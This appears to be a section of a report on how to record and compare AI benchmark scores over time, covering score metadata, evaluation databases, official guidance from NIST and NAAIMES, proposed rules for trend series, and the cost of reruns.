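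- Family: a group of related benchmarks, such as everything called SWE-bench.
- Composite: a named collection that presents several benchmarks together, if the score comes from one.
- Benchmark: a single test with its own items and scoring method.
- Split: a part of the benchmark, such as the algebra problems.
- Metric: the scoring rule, such as single-attempt accuracy.

One of their examples is a GPT-5 score of 99.4% on "MATH". Its full path is the MATH family, Artificial Analysis' collection, MATH-500, the "advanced-math" split, and accuracy as the metric. The path shows that the score comes from the 500-problem sample, so it doesn't belong on a line with Level 5 scores. The same labels would keep SWE-bench Verified separate from SWE-bench Pro.

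The path leaves out scaffold, budget and reasoning effort. Reuel and colleagues also give Artificial Analysis' MATH-500 score for GPT-5 as 98.9%, and nothing in the path shows why this differs from 99.4%. Different reasoning effort is one possible cause. The gap is only two or three problems, but this close to the ceiling it amounts to 0.6 logits.

The project's software takes a benchmark's version from its name, so it could miss the change in FrontierMath if a source called both versions "FrontierMath Tier 4".

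Evaluation Cards has separate fields for settings and shows a warning when important ones are empty, which they usually are. On agent benchmarks, every result in the collection lacks the evaluation plan and limits.

Two principles in the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* suit a time series well. The project never estimates a missing score, and it shows results from developers and outsiders side by side without merging them. It also keeps the model name the source used, which would help readers spot mistakes like the one that attributed GPT-5.4's score to GPT-5 Pro.

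### Recording the run

Evaluation Cards takes its scores from a database of individual runs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes this database and its file format. Each record must give the source, harness, model and results. Optional fields record the test date, the temperature, the token limit and the service that ran the model. A companion file can hold the answer and score for every item.

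The harness field would have explained a well-known discrepancy between two published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU. The scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, differed because they were measured with different harnesses. The gap is 0.61 logits, about the same as the scaffold effect in the worked example of a false acceleration.

Item-level files can reveal problems that a headline score hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer with the official record. On one benchmark, the old and new runs used different examples because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, one model's official score was zero because its recorded answers were empty.

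Contributors correct or retract an accepted record by adding a separate entry, and nobody can overwrite the original. The database also keeps conflicting scores for the same model. An analyst can therefore see what a chart was based on before a correction.

The database holds about 230,000 results, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, but they are thinly documented. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the rows don't identify the service that ran the model. Much of this is because 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website about research papers, and papers often omit such details. But even when each of the 31 source formats counts equally, on average only 23% of a format's rows include the temperature and token limit.

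Model names are also inconsistent. The list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 runs each. Neither name distinguishes the June 2024 version from the October one. The designers leave it to analysts to merge duplicates. This avoids false merges, but it also means that nobody should plot the raw records directly.

### Defining a standard setting for each benchmark

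*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) presents BenchPress, a table of public scores used to predict scores that nobody has measured. The main version covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 23% of the cells.

Each benchmark in BenchPress has a canonical setting. For SWE-bench Verified, this is one attempt at each of the 500 tasks in a standard scaffold, which rules out OpenAI's runs on 477 tasks. Every score has a field that shows whether it matches the canonical setting. For example, on some tests meant to be run without tools, a score obtained with Python can fill a gap but is marked as not matching. The wider collection also has separate columns for Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0, and for BrowseComp with and without context management.

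This design would have prevented several of the false comparisons in coding and agent benchmarks. However, its rule for conflicting scores works poorly for trends. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the developer's release announcement, then its other documents, then independent leaderboards. For o3-mini on FrontierMath, that order would put OpenAI's score ahead of Epoch AI's much lower one. They also keep one configuration per model, usually the one its developer emphasises, so reasoning effort can differ between models.

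They accept this mixture because they want to predict roughly where a model will score, and a single controlled setting would leave too little data. That is sensible for prediction. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) uses the table in the same way, testing another prediction method on a version with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. But anyone who fits a rate of progress to the table should first filter it by the canonical mark and by source.

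### Official guidance

The US standards institute NIST has published draft guidance, but no requirements, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, known as AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from Princeton University researchers, describes the draft's advice that evaluators should quantify uncertainty, document their settings, qualify their claims and consider publishing item-level results along with averages. The draft treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that prompt formats and task environments can cause systematic differences, or setting offsets, that the statistical analysis may not cover.

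The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they run each task five times in their own work. Repeated runs would show how consistent an agent is and reduce the noise in a trend, but they would not reduce the offsets caused by mixing benchmark versions and scaffolds.

NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, offers more detailed advice. Its ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all settings, and to keep complete logs. It also says that evaluators should always score every model the same way, but may vary prompts and settings between models if the aim is to find each model's best performance.

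NAAIMES also recommends numbering versions of an evaluation by the size of the change, with a major number for a new design, a minor one for adjustments and a third for bug fixes. Capability trends need a stricter rule, because even a small fix can change scores. METR corrected its curve-fitting, which would count as a bug fix under this scheme, and the correction shortened some recent time horizons by up to 20%. The version number should show whether old and new scores are comparable, however small the change in the code.

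The network's advice doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers evaluators to other documents for guidance on agents. It therefore offers little help with joining agent scores from several years into one trend. It does point to a firmer rule in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories' model evaluations to be reproducible and valid both inside and outside the test.

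### A minimum record for one score

A useful record can be much shorter than a full evaluation report. The table lists 12 proposed fields and shows how to fill them in for a real score, using an example record from Reuel and colleagues. The company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on GPQA Diamond and reported an accuracy of 84.3%.

| Proposed field | Entry for this score |
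|---|---|
| Model version and release date | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 (the record itself has no release date) |
| Benchmark, variant and version | GPQA Diamond, from a public copy of the dataset; no version number |
| Items solved and items run | 167 of 198, worked out from the score |
| Scoring rule and attempts per item | Accuracy; number of attempts missing |
| Harness and version | Writer's wasp, version 0.3.0 |
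| Scaffold and tools | Missing; the test needs neither |
| Prompt, temperature and reasoning effort | Missing |
| Token and time limits, and treatment of failed requests | Missing |
| Access route | The model's weights, run with the SGLang software |
| Evaluator and relation to the developer | Writer, a third party |
| Date of the test | 18 April 2026 |
| Uncertainty and item-level results | Missing; the standard error is about 2.6 points |

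A capability time series should record both the model's release date and the test date. Writer ran this test about five months after the model came out, so a chart that used the test date would place the score too late.

The number of items is just as easy to get wrong. In Evaluation Cards, the description attached to this score covers the whole GPQA benchmark and gives 448 questions. But the reported score, 0.843434..., is exactly 167/198, which confirms that the test was the smaller Diamond set. Using 448 would give a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 2.6.

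The most important missing detail is probably the token limit, because a low limit could have cut off some of Kimi's answers. The score shows the model's approximate level, but an analyst should not use it to judge whether Kimi was two points ahead of a rival that someone else tested.

An empty scaffold field would be much more serious for an agent. Its record should include the scaffold's name and version, the tools, and whether the agent could access the internet or the project's history.

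### Proposed rules for the series

A trend can be misleading even when each score is well recorded, because the maintainer still decides which scores to join. The rules below are proposals, and each addresses an error that has occurred or is easy to make with published scores.

| Proposed rule | Error it would prevent |
|---|---|
| State whether the series tracks models or systems | The Remote Labor Index record went from 2.5% for a commercial agent to 41.3% under a model's name, which mixes progress in models and in products |
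| Never join variants under one name | Joining the two versions of FrontierMath Tier 4 turns a 10-point gain into one of 48 points |
| At every change of setting, run several models in both the old and new settings | With only Haiku to link two scaffolds on GAIA, the estimate for Gemini would be 37 points too low |
| Keep old results and give every setting a version number | Mixing METR's horizons from before and after its March 2026 correction would change the apparent gap between recent models |
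| Mark self-reported scores, and publish the fit with and without them | From o3-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, the gain on FrontierMath is 0.26 or 1.60 logits, depending on whose o3-mini score the analyst uses |
| Show the uncertainty of every score and every link | Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon looks precise, but its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours |
| Leave missing scores blank | A copied score made GPT-5 Pro appear as good as a model released seven months later |

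Epoch AI already follows part of this list for SWE-bench Verified. It numbers its versions, reruns key models and keeps older results off the default chart.

Removing self-reported scores from the fit also removes models that have no independent score, so the slope may change because the remaining models come from a different period or from different developers. Fitting the trend twice to only the models with both kinds of score, once with the developers' scores and once with the independent ones, can separate this effect from that of the score source. If the two slopes agree, the source of the scores probably makes little difference to the trend for those models.

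The chart should also show the uncertainty of a link separately. If a bridge run overestimates the new scaffold's offset by 0.2 logits, every later corrected score will be 0.2 logits too low. Separate error bars on the points would suggest that such errors average out. A chart can show the shared error more accurately by drawing the later part of the line twice, once for each end of the offset's plausible range.

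In a second document, AI 800-3, NIST describes a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty of the scores themselves. The method uses a type of regression that allows for differences between test items. NIST illustrates it with 22 models on three benchmarks and finds that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### One scaffold for all, or the best for each?

A maintainer who tracks models on an agent benchmark has to choose between two imperfect designs. One is to run every model in the same scaffold, with the same tools and instructions, so that no developer can gain by building a special product for the test. But the series would then underestimate a model that does badly in unfamiliar software, as GPT-5.4 did in CORE-Agent.

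Using the best scaffold for each model avoids that error. As NAAIMES notes, a prompt that works badly for a model is weak evidence of what the model could do with a suitable one. But evaluators or developers may keep adjusting the scaffold until the score on this test goes up. Some of the gain will then be luck, and some will come from tricks that don't work on other tasks. A developer with more money can also try more versions.

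NAAIMES's main safeguard is to choose the settings on one set of items and report the score on another. It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, but says the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages.

On small agent benchmarks, those percentages would leave too few tasks for the final test. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so its final test would have between 18 and 27. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error would be 10 to 12 percentage points, enough to hide most differences between successive models. METR's approach of choosing a scaffold on separate practice tasks is more practical, provided those tasks closely resemble the test tasks.

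The maintainer should also give every model the same allowance for tuning, such as five configurations and two days of an engineer's time, and publish the configurations that failed. Otherwise the newest models may get the most tuning because more users are interested in them, which would make the measured trend too steep.

There is a good case for publishing both series, because the gap between them shows how much the choice of scaffold matters at each date. If the two series rise at the same rate, better scaffolds are probably not driving the trend.

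CAIS's results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro show why one series is not enough. A series with only the Terminus-2 scores could exaggerate the gain in programming. One with only the Codex scores would omit the newer model's better performance in a plain scaffold, which is useful to people who build their own agents.

Publishing both a shared-scaffold series and a best-scaffold series costs more and gives readers two answers about how fast AI is improving. The maintainer can limit the cost by running the best-scaffold test only for models that set a record on the shared scaffold, although this could miss a model poorly suited to that scaffold. The choice of headline series should depend on how it will be used. A safety team that wants to know what a model might do when used skillfully needs the higher of the two scores, while a researcher estimating progress in the models themselves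 should start with the shared-scaffold series.

Both series should include the cost of each run. In data from the CocoaBench benchmark, Batzner and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds, but cheaper and faster on average in Codex. A chart of accuracy alone would not show these differences.

### What good records cost

Keeping better records takes little effort, because the evaluator already knows the settings and only has to save them. New runs are expensive. IBM Research reports an estimate of up to $370,000 to reproduce the aggregated results in Every Eval Ever once. That estimate excludes agent tests, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost the most.

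A time series needs far fewer reruns than that. Under the early limit of $2 per task, running SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks cost at most $1,462 per model, so testing four old models in a new scaffold would have cost less than $6,000. Runs with a modern budget cost more, but an evaluator can save money by using fewer tasks. By the earlier arithmetic for bridge runs, testing one model on 500 tasks estimates the offset with a standard error of 0.46 logits. Testing four models on 125 randomly chosen tasks each takes the same number of attempts and reduces the standard error to about 0.26, provided the models' errors are independent.

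When a benchmark changes only some of its items, item-level results can link the old and new versions without any new runs. At least 29 of the 41 private problems in the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4 are unchanged from the first. If Epoch AI published each model's results by problem number, analysts could compare old and new models on those 29 alone. The comparison would be noisy, but the faulty problems would no longer affect it.

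Evaluators can't rerun a closed model after it is retired, so they should make bridge runs as soon as the developer announces a retirement date. They should also save every answer so they can regrade it if the answer key turns out to be wrong, as Epoch AI did for one Tier 4 problem. But stored answers can't show how the model would have done with different tools.

An open-weight model can be a permanent reference, since anyone with the weights can run it in each new setting. The evaluator should keep the serving software and number format fixed, so that changes in the score reflect the setting under test. One such model isn't enough, because it may respond to a new scaffold differently from the closed models at the frontier, and it will eventually be too weak for the hardest tests.

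Predicted scores are not a substitute for these runs. BenchPress's predictions have a median error of 4.6 points on scores withheld from its table. At a true score of 80%, this error is about 0.3 logits, half the scaffold effect in the worked example. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that BenchPress predicts what the mixed public record would show, which may differ from the result of a controlled test. A trend that included these predictions would therefore retain some of the mixing of benchmark versions and scaffolds that the runs are meant to remove.

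If an evaluator publishes full transcripts from a private test, future models may train on the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme that hides its test data from models before testing. But secrecy makes mistakes like those in FrontierMath harder for outsiders to find. A reasonable compromise is to publish only problem numbers and pass or fail marks, and let independent reviewers check the questions under a confidentiality agreement.

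Developers can still leave fields blank, and Batzner and colleagues expect some to withhold the settings of proprietary systems. A company may have good reasons to protect the design of its scaffold, but secrecy seems harder to justify for the number of tasks, the number of attempts or the token limit. OpenAI, for example, has named every task it left out. Maintainers of public charts could encourage disclosure by drawing scores that lack these basic facts as hollow points and leaving them out of the main fit.
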